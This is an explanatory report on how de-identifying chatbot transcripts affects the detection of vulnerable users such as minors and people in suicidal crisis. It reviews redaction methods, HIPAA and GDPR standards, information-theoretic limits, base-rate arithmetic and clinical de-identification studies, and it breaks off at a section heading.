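# Does stripping identity from chat transcripts destroy the signals needed to spot vulnerable users?

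## What is removed from a transcript, and what a detector needs

Companies that run chatbots keep transcripts of users' conversations. Their staff, and sometimes outside researchers, study these transcripts to learn how people use the product and where it harms them. They usually de-identify the transcripts first, which means removing or replacing details that point to a particular person. The reason for doing this is that people tell chatbots about debts, illnesses and marriages, and few would want a stranger to read that under their name.

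Some harms, however, depend on who the user is. An answer that suits an adult can be wrong for a minor. When a user is in crisis, the chat may hold the only sign of trouble. Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old at the centre of NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. Users may also be repeat targets, people whom one or more offenders harm or pursue more than once. A single message from a repeat target can look like an ordinary quarrel.

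Whether de-identification hides these users from a detector (any person or program that looks for them) depends on what it removes. "Identity" in a transcript has four parts. Direct identifiers, such as a name, email address or phone number, single out or locate one person. Traits are facts that many people share, such as an age band, an illness or a living situation. Linkage is the knowledge that two conversations came from the same user. The last is the route back to the account, which lets somebody reach the person.

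### One transcript, stripped in four steps

Take an invented example. Late one evening in March, a user types:

> I'm Maya Lindqvist, I'm 15, I go to Harlow Park High in Dayton. Tess Moran from my class posted the photos again. My foster mom thinks I'm over it. I haven't slept since Sunday and I keep thinking nobody would notice if I was gone. Don't call the house, 555-0142, she'd freak out.

Besides this message, the company has the account's email address, a stated birth year that would make its owner 19, and two earlier conversations from the past three weeks. In one, the user named Tess Moran and asked how to get a photo taken down. In the other, the user asked how long a person can go without sleep.

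Software replaces direct identifiers, such as names, schools, towns and phone numbers, with tags, so a message might begin "I'm [PERSON], I'm 15, I go to [SCHOOL] in [LOCATION]". A reader still knows nearly everything that matters: a classmate is harassing a 15-year-old in foster care, who has stopped sleeping and thinks about being gone. But the reader cannot tell that the [PERSON] who posted the photos this week is the same [PERSON] mentioned three weeks ago, because every name becomes the same tag.

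Removing the traits as well takes out the age, the class, the foster mother, and the [SCHOOL] tag, which gives away about as much as the school's name did. Two sentences of substance remain, in which somebody posted the photos again, and the writer hasn't slept and feels that nobody would notice their absence. The distress is as clear as before, and "again" hints at repetition. But the writer could be 15 or 50, and the style is the only remaining clue to their age.

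The next step removes the code that links the girl's three conversations, so an analyst can no longer compare them. They now seem to come from three different people, one asking about photos, one asking about sleep and one having a bad night. The first two seem harmless. The analyst can't see her decline over three weeks, and a count of users may include her three times.

Removing the link between a transcript and the user's account doesn't change the text, so a reader can learn as much from the message as before. But the company can no longer alert a parent or ask anyone to check on the user.

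These steps need not come in this order, and real projects mix them. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), researchers gathered 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 donors in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. They replaced identifiers with tags but kept each donor's history together, so conversations could still be linked to the same donor. Lebanon's national crisis line is anonymous, and nobody can connect a call record to a national identifier. Its operators still assess each caller's suicide risk on a standard scale, and *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tests language models on redacted transcripts of those calls.

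### The methods and their names

Redaction means deleting an identifier or replacing it with a tag such as [PERSON]. A surrogate is a realistic false value, such as "Joan Pike" in place of "Tess Moran". Surrogates are consistent if the same person always gets the same one, which lets a reader see that one classmate keeps coming up. Software does much of this work but misses some identifiers. In *DelusionEval* (2026), a study of how chatbots behave with delusional users, researchers ran the transcripts through one program that detects identifiers and another that generates false ones. Eight team members then read the candidate passages and fixed what the software had missed.

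A pseudonym is a code that stands for one user and keeps that user's conversations linked. Other people in the text can be given pseudonyms too. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of young people's private social media messages, labelled each participant SELF and gave every conversation partner a number that stayed the same throughout the archive. Under that scheme, Tess Moran would have the same number in both conversations where Maya names her, so the pattern would survive without the name.

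Aggregation replaces individual records with figures about groups, such as the share of conversations in a month that mention self-harm. Analysts often set an aggregation threshold, the minimum number of users or conversations a group must have before they report on it.

Data is anonymous when nobody can realistically work out whom it concerns. Working that out is called re-identification. Anonymisation describes this result more than a technique, and the result is hard to reach with free text. In a Stanford trial of a chatbot for self-reflection, analysed in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), researchers scanned all 17,930 turns for direct identifiers and found none. The text still contained the names of schools and employers and the first names of friends, so the researchers paraphrased the conversations instead of quoting them. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues that conversation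 logs are generally hard to anonymise and that superficial redaction is not enough, so their keepers should restrict access and hold less data.

Some projects also remove all records from certain users. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test set built largely from real conversations with companion chatbots, replaces dates with relative ones ("three days ago"), removes schools and employers, and deletes every record of a user under 18. Deleting these records is a defensible way to protect children, but it also means that nobody can use the set to study how companion chatbots treat them.

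### What two legal standards demand

The best-known checklist comes from American health law. Under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, a health provider or insurer may treat a record as de-identified if it follows the "Safe Harbor" method. As the US Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS, sets out in its guidance, the method requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier:

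- names, phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code where that area holds more than 20,000 people;
- all parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89;
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses;
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometrics, and full-face photographs;
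- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The holder must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the person.

Safe Harbor requires the removal only of ages over 89, and even those may be grouped as "90 or older". Cook, who writes on data privacy, explains that extreme values identify people more readily. For example, a newspaper might run a story about a local woman who turns 100. Maya's birthday would have to be removed, but "I'm 15" could stay, and so could the fact that she lives in foster care. The rule on names covers only the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The name of her classmate, Tess Moran, could therefore stay unless the holder knew that it would identify Maya.

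Safe Harbor also lets the holder attach a code for re-identifying the record later, as long as the holder does not derive the code from information about the person or disclose how re-identification works. Of the four parts of identity, the list strips out direct identifiers but leaves most traits in place. Its date rule keeps only the year, so three conversations in three weeks become three conversations in one year, which is a greater loss than one might expect. The statute covers health providers, insurers, clearing houses and their contractors, so it usually does not apply to a general chatbot company, but the list is still a useful yardstick.

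European law uses a test instead of such a list. Under Recital 26 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, a person is identifiable if anyone could identify them, directly or indirectly, by "means reasonably likely to be used". Those means include singling someone out. Cost, time and available technology help determine which means are reasonably likely to be used. Pseudonymised data that someone could attribute to a person with additional information remains personal data under the same recital.

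The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, interprets the test in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. Under the draft, identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a given context, with or without a name, so that they can be treated differently. The board's example is a street where many people wear black suits and many have dogs, but only one person has both. The description "Fifteen, in foster care, at war with a classmate over photos" could pick out one girl in Dayton in the same way.

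The draft offers three criteria for anonymity: no record has a unique combination of attributes, nobody can match records to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual. It also notes that a record becomes more likely to be unique as it grows. Privacy and detection therefore conflict, because joining Maya's three conversations makes her decline visible but also makes her easier to single out. The EDPB treats data as definitely not anonymous if someone is clearly using it to evaluate, treat or influence a specific individual.

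### Three jobs for a detector

That last rule bears on some uses of a detector and not on others, because people want detectors for different jobs.

The most immediate response is one made within the chat. The system is already talking to the user, so it doesn't need their legal name or a way to contact them later. It does need to know their traits, and it may need to remember earlier conversations. Stripping stored transcripts afterwards doesn't affect the live reply, but it makes it harder to check later whether that reply was safe. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Safe for Whom?*. They put general health and finance questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model rate each answer for safety on a seven-point scale. In the context-blind rating, the judge saw only the question and the answer. In the context-aware rating,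 it also saw a profile of the user written by professionals in health care or finance. For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from 5 ("safe") in the blind rating to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") in the context-aware one. For users of low vulnerability, the blind score was about right or slightly too strict.

The judge was a language model that the team did not validate at scale against human experts, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size. In a second experiment, the team added up to five facts about the user to the question, choosing either facts that users would probably disclose or facts that professionals thought relevant to safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap, so even an untouched transcript may lack what an evaluator needs.

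Finding an individual is a different task, because someone has to connect a worrying conversation to an account and then to a person or a guardian. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports a failure at this task in OpenAI's protections for teenagers, where an alert is useless unless it reaches the right parent. Finding someone requires a route back to that person and usually requires linkage, and it cannot be done with data that is anonymous in the European sense.

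Counting cases in a population requires much less information. A researcher who wants to know how many minors discuss self-harm with a chatbot needs to identify the transcripts in which they do, and to link those from the same child so that no one is counted twice. The researcher doesn't need names or account details. The result can be a harmless aggregate, like the HHS example of a report that gives only the average age of a health plan's members.

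### Why stripping can only lose information

A theorem from information theory sets a limit on all three jobs. Let X be the full record, Y the fact of interest (whether the user is a minor, say) and T the stripping step, so that T(X) is the stripped record. Mutual information, written I(Y;X), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero if X says nothing about Y. The data processing inequality, which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* states for deterministic and random processing alike, then gives

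I(Y;T(X)) ≤ I(Y;X).

No redaction, surrogate or rewriting can make a record more informative about Y than the original was. The information lost is exactly I(Y;X | T(X)), which is what a reader of the stripped record T(X) would still learn about Y from seeing the original X. This follows because T(X) adds nothing about Y for someone who already has X, so the two together contain I(Y;X), which is the sum of the stripped record's information, I(Y;T(X)), and the loss. The loss is zero when the removed material adds no information about Y beyond what the remaining material provides.

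This condition explains why the information lost by a removal depends on what else stays in the transcript. First names go in and out of fashion, so "Maya" is weak evidence of age. Deleting the name loses no information about age while "I'm 15" stays in the text, but it does if the stated age is deleted too. The inequality describes an ideal reader, though. A real detector uses only part of the available information, so it may lose less than the theory allows, or even improve if the names were adding noise. Clinical studies have mostly found small losses from removing names and contact details.

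Sometimes the thing to hide and the thing to detect are nearly the same, and then no design escapes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MaSS*, proved a bound for this case, on the assumption that the full record settles both attributes. If the processed data may leak at most m units of information about a hidden attribute S, the information n that it can keep about a useful attribute U satisfies

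n ≤ m + H(U|S),

where H(U|S) is the uncertainty about U that remains for someone who knows S. Their illustration uses photographs of faces: hide age, and some information about hair colour must go too, because grey hair betrays age. Put age in the place of S and "is a minor" in the place of U. Anyone who knows a user's age knows whether the user is a minor, so H(U|S) is zero and n cannot exceed m. A dataset that hides age perfectly cannot reveal who is a minor. It can hide the exact age and give away only which side of 18 the user falls on, which leaks at most one bit. Suicidal distress is another matter. Age predicts it only loosely, H(U|S) is large, and the bound leaves room to hide the one and keep most of the other.

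### Rare conditions and false alarms

Information in the record is not enough if the condition is rare. Three numbers govern how useful an alarm is. Recall, r, is the share of true cases that the detector finds. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. The base rate, p, is the share of all users who are true cases. Out of N users the detector correctly flags r × p × N and wrongly flags f × (1 − p) × N, so its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is

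precision = r*p / (r*p + f*(1 − p)).

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* calls conversations that raise such concerns "extremely rare". The estimate is based on what people typed, and not everyone at risk is so visible to others, as Rottenberg's parents know, but this report uses it as p.

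Suppose a detector finds 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of other users. Among a million users there are 1,500 true cases. The detector finds 1,350 of them and raises 9,985 false alarms, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 12%. Finding every true case would raise precision only to 13%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 57%. Precision is much higher when the trait is common. If one user in ten were a minor, 91% of the flags from a detector of minors with the original error rates would be correct.

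Stripping a transcript can worsen each of these terms. Vaguer text lowers r or raises f. Losing a trait forces the detector to treat everyone as an average user. If a group of users had five times the usual base rate, the same detector would reach a precision of 40% when applied to that group alone, but an analyst who cannot see who belongs to the group would get only the overall 12%.

Linkage matters even more in this calculation, because without it a detector cannot tell that two conversations come from the same user. If the detector flags a user only after alarms in two separate conversations, and its errors are independent, recall drops from 90% to 81%, the false-alarm rate drops from 1% to 0.01%, and precision rises to 92%. The true gain would be smaller because real errors are not independent. For example, a crime novelist who sets off the alarm in one conversation will probably set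 it off again in another.

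## Removing names and contact details: the clinical evidence

Most measurements of how much an analysis loses when names and contact details are removed come from medicine. Researchers want to read doctors' notes because they contain details that the coded fields of a health record leave out. But the notes are also full of names, dates, wards and phone numbers, so hospitals remove these in bulk. At the University of California, San Francisco, over 600 researchers have gained access to more than 130 million notes de-identified by an open program called Philter, according to *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026).

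### How a pipeline finds and hides identifiers

A pipeline first has to find the identifiers, and the oldest way to do this is with rules. A pattern such as "three digits, a hyphen, four digits" catches the phone number in Maya's message, and a list of first names catches "Tess". Rules are fast and anyone can inspect them, but they find only what their writers anticipated. They miss the surname Moran if no list includes it. They also flag ordinary words that match a name, so a list that includes "Grace" will flag "grace period".

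Trained models use context instead. People mark every identifier in a large set of notes, and the model learns from those examples to label each word as part of a name, a date, an address or none of these. It can detect a surname that wasn't in those notes because the word follows "Dr". Some recent systems use a large language model for the whole task, with written instructions and perhaps one worked example.

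MedDeID, the pipeline that Hellemans and colleagues built for Dutch-language notes in Antwerp, combines these methods. A small trained model marks the identifiers, and rules then correct its output, for example by extending a half-recognised date to include the year. The pipeline also searches each note for the patient and caregiver names that the hospital has on file. That search raised the recall of an older rule-based tool from 78.5% to 88.0%, but raised the trained model's recall only from 98.8% to 98.9%. A chatbot company could search for its account holder's name in the same way, but it has no record of Tess Moran's name.

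Once the pipeline finds an identifier, it can delete it, mask it with "XXXX", or replace it with a tag or surrogate. Dates need more care, because the order of events often matters more than the exact dates. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, a 2010 review by Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues, lists what de-identified records usually lacked: the sequence of illnesses and treatments, seasonal patterns, places and patients' occupations. A few systems at the time already shifted every date in a patient's record by the same random interval, as MedDeID does. Shifting every date by 40 days would preserve the three-week gap between Maya's conversations, which Safe Harbor's year-only rule would erase.

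MedDeID also makes ages less precise, by an amount that depends on the patient's age. Whole years are enough for an adult, but a paediatrician treating a two-month-old needs more detail than "0 years old".

Other tools are less precise with ages. *Redakto*, a tool for cleaning text before it reaches a language model, changes "this is a 54-year-old female" to "this is a [DATE] female" in an example from Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026). The software removed the age as a date, although Safe Harbor would have allowed it to stay. A policy of removing only direct identifiers can therefore also remove traits, depending on how the software classifies words.

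### Missed names and lost clinical words

De-identification software can compromise privacy by missing an identifier, or make a text less useful by removing a word that identified nobody. Vakili and Dalianis give an example of each from Swedish records in *Utility Preservation of Clinical Text After De-Identification* (2022). When the software missed the surname "Modig", the name stood out because every other name had been replaced with a tag. Among surrogates, which are invented names, it would have gone unnoticed, since a reader can't tell which names are real. The software also mistook "tibia", the shin bone, for a place. Tags work better in this case, because a reader who sees a location tag where a bone should be can guess what happened, while an invented town gives no warning. The clinical staff whom the researchers consulted strongly preferred tags for this reason.

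Wrong removals damage later analysis more than the same number of random deletions would, because they are concentrated in certain kinds of words. Software wrongly removes words that look like identifiers, such as abbreviations, numbers, capitalised words and diseases named after people. In the Swedish records, it labelled TBC, an abbreviation for tuberculosis, as an organisation. An analyst who later counts tuberculosis cases will find too few and cannot recover the removed words. Privacy officers have good reason to accept such errors, since a leaked name can cause a scandal and a missing diagnosis rarely does. They tend to tune the software to catch every name, which makes it remove more of the surrounding text too.

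The amount of non-identifying text removed depends heavily on the tool. Hellemans and colleagues tested several tools on 100 notes from a general practice. General-purpose detectors from OpenAI and OpenMed removed 11.46% and 8.25% of the non-identifying text, while a model trained on hospital notes removed 0.29%. The hospital model also found more of the real identifiers than either general-purpose detector, but it caught only 87.0% of identifying text in the general practice notes, compared with 98.9% in hospital notes.

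In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 wrongly removed pieces of text for each of several tools on two sets of notes. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each removal changed something clinically relevant, and physicians then rated the relevant ones as low or high in severity.

| Notes | Tool | Clinically relevant, out of 500 wrong removals | High severity |
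|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Deidentify (modified) | 22 | 15 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 |
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 444 | 387 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 |

On the referral letters, Llama 3.3, a general language model, made far fewer wrong removals than ClinicalBERT with Presidio (2,404 against 29,609), but the share that deleted relevant information was the highest of any tool. Scaling up from the samples gives roughly 430 relevant losses for Llama and 830 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio. On the discharge summaries, at least half of each tool's wrong removals deleted relevant information.

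Aghakasiri and colleagues also tested an automatic check that some developers use. A model assigns diagnosis codes to a note before and after stripping, and the note counts as intact if the codes match. The results correlated poorly with the human judgments. One reason is that a patient's history, family status or job seldom affects the code, so the software can delete these details and the note will still pass. These details often show that somebody is vulnerable. For example, the software could delete the mention of Maya's foster home from the record of her clinic visit, and the record would still pass.

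### Small losses in the older studies

The older studies mostly found that errors of this kind did not ruin later analysis. They usually ran or trained a program for a clinical task on both the original and the stripped text, then compared the scores.

*Large-scale evaluation of automated clinical note de-identification* (Deléger, Molnar and colleagues, 2013) was the largest early test. It used 3,503 notes of more than 22 types from a large American children's hospital, in which people had marked 30,815 identifiers by hand. The best software found 91.9% of these with a precision of 95.1%, about as good as two human annotators on a shared sample. Removing the identifiers made almost no difference to the results of a program that extracted the names of medicines. This is reassuring about medicines, but it may not hold for other kinds of information, because a patient's name reveals very little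 about whether the nearby text mentions a medicine.

*Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?* (Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller, 2022) describes a 2014 study in which Meystre and colleagues examined de-identified clinical text without testing it on a later task. De-identification altered between 1.2% and 3% of the clinical concepts, a loss they considered small but not negligible. The tools did worse on diseases named after people, mistaking between 10% and 49% of them for personal names.

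The study by Obeid and colleagues (2019) comes closest of these older experiments to looking for a person in trouble. It tested nine kinds of model on recognising altered mental status, meaning confusion or reduced consciousness, in emergency notes, and found no significant difference between original and de-identified text. But a doctor who sees a confused patient usually writes "confused", which doesn't identify anyone, so de-identification should leave it in.

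Berg and colleagues (2020) then tested how imprecise the software could get before it did harm. Using Swedish hospital notes, they adjusted their detector to flag more and more words as identifiers. Its recall rose from 93% to nearly 100%, but its precision fell from 96% to 13%, and by then it was flagging about a third of all clinical terms. They trained models on the resulting notes to pick out drugs, disorders, findings and body parts. With moderate precision the losses were small, and they were smallest when surrogates replaced the identifiers. Deleting every sentence that contained an identifier did the most harm, as *Evaluating the Impact of Text De-Identification on Downstream NLP Tasks* (Lothritz, Lebichot and colleagues, 2023) also notes in its summary of the study. For example, deleting a sentence that contains "82 year old man with Alzheimer's" because of the age also removes the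 diagnosis. Under the same policy, Maya's message would lose the sentence about the photos because it contains Tess Moran's name.

In their Swedish work, Vakili and Dalianis trained models on real and on pseudonymised records for three tasks: assigning diagnosis codes, judging how certain a stated diagnosis was, and picking out clinical terms. Statistical tests showed no significant drop in performance from pseudonymisation on any of the tasks.

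*Clinical Text Anonymization, its Influence on Downstream NLP Tasks* (Ben Cheikh Larbi et al., 2023) is the broadest comparison, covering seven techniques, six datasets and five types of task. Replacing identifiers with "XXXX" changed scores by between −1.2% and +1.6%, and the only statistically significant change was a gain. Masking all numbers lowered scores by 5.1% on a dataset about drugs and their doses, where the numbers were part of the answer. Merging the texts of four patients into one, the strongest technique tested, lowered scores by between 7% and 37%.

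They also tested how much protection each technique gave. A hypothetical attacker who held all 3,500 original texts matched each stripped text to the original that shared the most words with it. The attacker picked the right original every time after ordinary de-identification, and 28% of the time after four-way merging. This is a worst case, but an insider at a chatbot company who has both the raw and the stripped logs would be in this position. Removing identifiers left nearly all the other words in place, which is why it neither affected the models' scores nor stopped this attacker.

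Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about detectors. The "original" hospital texts were already pseudonymised, so the comparison was largely between false names and no names. The team also trained its models on stripped text and tested them on unstripped text. This matches how a company might train a detector on stripped logs and then monitor live chats, but it is the reverse of searching stripped logs for users in danger.

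Lothritz and colleagues, who worked with a bank and outside medicine, replaced only personal names, in six ways, and measured the effect on nine tasks. Replacing names hardly affected the detection of fraudulent emails. The model BERT scored 0.994 out of 1 with the original names and between 0.994 and 0.996 without them. Scores fell on some tasks, however, when a model was trained on original text and then run on stripped text. On a test of bias in news articles, the score fell from 0.653 to between 0.546 and 0.609. Models trained on stripped text did not show this drop. A company that builds a distress detector on raw chats and later runs it on redacted logs could therefore lose accuracy from the mismatch, even if the redaction removed nothing important.

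Their results do not settle whether surrogates should be consistent. Consistent false names ranked best overall with BERT, but inconsistent ones ranked best with a second model, ERNIE. Most of the tasks also used single sentences, pairs of sentences or individual emails, in which few people appear more than once. A test of consistency needs texts in which the same person, such as a classmate, appears repeatedly and it matters that the mentions can be linked.

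In contrast, Lampoltshammer and colleagues reported in 2019 that anonymisation could significantly worsen sentiment analysis of Twitter posts, according to Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues' review of earlier work. Tweets resemble chat messages much more than discharge summaries do. They are also short, which may explain the result, since one deleted handle or place name can be a tenth of the text.

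### Dialogues, housing and psychiatric cases

Studies since 2024 have used text closer to chat or examined facts more relevant to vulnerability, and their results vary more than those of earlier studies.

Saha and colleagues trained models on original text and tested them on text redacted with Redakto's methods. In one experiment, the models classified 5,541 things physicians said to patients by their purpose. In the other, they predicted from the text of European Court of Human Rights cases whether the court had found a violation. These cases contained an average of 86 private details each, so redaction changed a good deal of text. The best model scored 0.86 on the originals, 0.86 when descriptive tags replaced the private details, 0.85 with random strings and 0.84 with "XXXX". Scores were lower for documents with more private details, but the drop was about the same without redaction, so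 the cause was probably the documents' length and difficulty.

Both tasks suit redaction well. A court case spends pages describing what the state did to an applicant, and the applicant's name adds nothing to that description. The medical experiment used only the physicians' side of the conversation, so it did not test how well a model would interpret patients' words after redaction.

The results were worse for customer-service chats. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) compared several ways of removing identifiers from a public set of more than 10,000 such conversations. Two standard industry tools, Microsoft's Presidio and Google's DLP, left the text usable but found only 56% and 65% of the identifiers. A method that deletes words found 98%, but a small model trained on the remaining text to predict the original conversation's sentiment was off by an average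 of 0.417 on a scale from −1 to 1. A local language model that replaced identifiers with surrogates found 99% of them, and the sentiment error was 0.029. On questions whose answer involved a name or other identifier, accuracy was 26% after deletion and 96% after substitution.

This result doesn't establish how ordinary redaction would perform, because the deleting method removes any word to which a language model assigns a low probability in context, whether or not it is a name. To reach 98%, it has to remove a great many words. In a conversation about self-harm, these might well include the drug or the bridge. The 96% is also partly due to the scoring, because the researchers turned the surrogates back into the real names before they marked the answers, which can't be done with deleted words. They asked these questions about only 50 conversations.

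A standard sentiment program gave 99.7% of the conversations the same label (positive, neutral or negative) before and after deletion. Most of the emotional wording must therefore have survived, which makes the loss in detection puzzling. Either three labels are too coarse to show the damage, or the small model failed to learn from the emotional wording left in the broken sentences. If the second explanation is right, a better detector might recover much of the loss.

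The clearest loss in a medical study was in detecting a trait, unstable housing. In *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 look for signs of it in original and de-identified versions of the same pregnant women's notes. Precision barely changed, at 0.936 before de-identification and 0.939 after, but recall fell from 0.781 to 0.704. This means GPT-4 missed about 30 of every 100 true cases after de-identification, up from about 22.

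This is the medical result that bears most directly on vulnerable users, because a detector has to infer unstable housing from scattered remarks. Two human readers who labelled the same notes agreed only moderately (0.589 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The de-identification process hid places and shifted or masked dates, both of which could be evidence of unstable housing. A shelter's name shows where somebody sleeps, and a date helps to show whether the homelessness is past or present. GPT-4 missed more cases after de-identification, but the cases it flagged were as likely to be correct as before, so a reviewer who looked only at flagged cases would not have noticed the loss.

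A psychiatric history can identify a patient even without a name, because it tells their life story. *Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026) therefore rewrites the whole story. It breaks a case into symptoms, treatments, diagnoses and the timing of each, changes the personal details, and has a language model write a new case from the result. In ten textbook cases, five psychiatrists proposed diagnoses that matched the correct ones about equally well for the rewritten version (0.719 on a scale to 1) and the original (0.725). They rated the risk of recognising the patient at 1.5 out of 5 for the *Anonpsy* version, compared with 2.8 for a plain rewrite by the same language model.

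A supporting analysis gives less encouraging results for the kind of text that most companies produce. Lim and Kim had GPT-5 diagnose all 90 cases and scored its answers in the same way. It scored 0.665 on the originals, 0.618 after simple masking of identifiers and 0.567 after Anonpsy's rewriting. On a separate measure of similarity in meaning, the masked cases were still very close to the originals (0.902, where 1 is identical). Masking therefore reduced accuracy somewhat but left the stories recognisable.

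Another drawback of Anonpsy for detecting vulnerable users is that it deliberately changes the patient's age and sex. The changes stay within limits that keep the diagnosis plausible, but those limits are not designed to keep every 17-year-old under 18. The system does keep the urgency of the visit fixed during rewriting. A dataset made this way could therefore support research on how crises present, but it would be unreliable for counting how many involve minors.

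### Suicide risk before and after

None of these studies tests whether de-identification makes suicidal people harder to detect. A search of preprints posted since June 2024 found no study that scores the same written texts for suicide risk before and after de-identification. The search did not cover abuse detection or older work.

Two papers address the question indirectly. *Transforming Sensitive Documents into Quantitative Data* (2025) describes a model that finds mentions of suicide attempts or suicidal thoughts in Swedish legal files about people in compulsory care. Researchers used software to write anonymised summaries, labelled 550 of them by hand and trained the model on those labels. Because they labelled the summaries rather than the original files, a case whose summary left out a suicide attempt would be labelled as having none, and the model would be marked correct for finding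 none. *HALF* (2025), a test of fairness in language models, removes signs of gender, country and age from social media posts about suicide and stress. It then inserts 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age group to see whether the model's prediction changes. This can show whether a detector responds to the writer's identity, but not how it would have classified the original post.

The only direct comparison uses voice recordings. *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 1,223 Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 18 describing themselves. A standard psychiatric interview had classed 53.4% of them as at risk. Because these classifications came from the interview and not the recordings, this is a fairer test than one where somebody has already written the answer into the data. The team disguised the voices in eight ways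 and trained a model to detect risk from each version.

The model was right 70.2% of the time on the original speech. Its accuracy was 68.0% with the best single disguise, which swaps the speaker's voice for another but keeps much of the original melody. It was 65.8% with the next best, which transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read the transcript, so only the words are kept. Averaging the predictions from these two gave 69.2%. Accuracy was significantly lower with the other six disguises than on the original speech. The voice swap also hid who was speaking, as speaker-matching software had a 51% error rate on the disguised recordings, no better than chance, compared with 18.5% on the originals.

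Cui and colleagues describe the combined result as comparable to the original, with a p-value of 0.677 for the difference (0.349 for the voice swap alone). A high p-value means that the data are compatible with no difference, but data from a small sample can also be compatible with a substantial one. The team set aside a tenth of the recordings, about 122, for testing. In a sample of that size, the gap between 70.2% and 68.0% is fewer than three adolescents, and the gap between 70.2% and 69.2% is about one.

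The uncertainty is easy to estimate. If two systems disagree about a share q of n test cases, in the sense that one is right and the other wrong, the 95% margin on the difference in their accuracy is roughly

1.96 × √(q/n).

If the systems disagree on a fifth of the recordings, the margin of error with 122 test recordings is about 8 percentage points, so a measured drop of 2.2 points could be anything from a true drop of about 10 to a true gain of almost 6. At that rate of disagreement, the team would have needed about 3,200 test recordings for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 2.2 points, and the whole dataset contains fewer than half that many.

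The comparison also favours the disguises a little, because the 69.2% comes from two models combined and the 70.2% from one, and averaging two models usually helps. The drops look larger when measured against chance. Calling every adolescent "at risk" would be right 53.4% of the time, so the model gains 16.8 points over that on original speech. The voice swap loses 13% of that gain and the transcript about a quarter. A system could also keep the same accuracy while missing more at-risk adolescents, if it raised fewer false alarms. The results suggest that a good disguise keeps most of the signal, but the study is too small to show whether it keeps all of it.

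### From hospital notes to chats

Much of the good news in these studies depends on the text having been written by clinicians. A clinician who writes a note has met the patient, knows their age and history, and has usually reached a conclusion. If the task is to detect that conclusion, the note already contains it in standard vocabulary, and removing the patient's name leaves it intact. Chatbot users don't write such assessments of themselves. A user who has lost their flat may only ask how to keep a car warm overnight on a particular street, so the detector has to infer the homelessness that a doctor would have recorded. GPT-4's missed housing cases suggest that the more a judgment depends on hints, the more likely it is that one of them was a place or date that de-identification removed.

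Plain statements of distress, like Maya's, should still come through a careful pipeline, as the clinical evidence suggests.

It is less certain that the pipeline would be accurate on chats. The hospital-trained Dutch model's recall fell by 12 points when it was used in a general practice, and chats differ from hospital notes much more than a general practice's notes do. People type names in lower case, misspell them and use nicknames. When Hellemans and colleagues changed how patients' names were formatted in one set of test notes, the same model's recall fell by up to 19 points. If a company responds by making its software remove more text, it will move towards the worst setting in the Swedish experiment, which also removed a third of the useful terms. Nobody has published an equivalent of the physicians' 500 judgments for chats, so we don't know how many of the wrongly removed words would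 refer to a pill, a weapon or a parent.

The clinical tests also score each note separately, so they can't measure what is lost when a person's conversations can no longer be linked. They don't test whether a writer's age can be inferred from the traits left after redaction, because a doctor's note normally states the patient's age.

Finally, explicit suicidal planning is rare among chatbot users, while most of the conditions in these tests are common. When the user base is large, a small loss in an average score can mean many missed people. The detector in the earlier example finds 90% of the 1,500 true cases among a million users, or 1,350 people. If de-identification cut its recall in the same proportion as it cut GPT-4's for housing, it would find 1,217. It would miss another 133 people, but its overall accuracy would fall by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, far too little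 to show up in any of the studies above.

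## How much the remaining wording reveals about age

Chats seldom state the user's age, unlike doctors' notes. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had a language model sort 1.24 million messages from donated ChatGPT histories by the kind of personal information in them. About a third contained some, but only one in 200 was mainly about the user's age. Messages about work or education were 17 times as common. Deleting stated ages therefore changes very little of a typical history, and whether anyone can still tell which users are minors depends on what the remaining text reveals.

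### Clues to age, and whose they are

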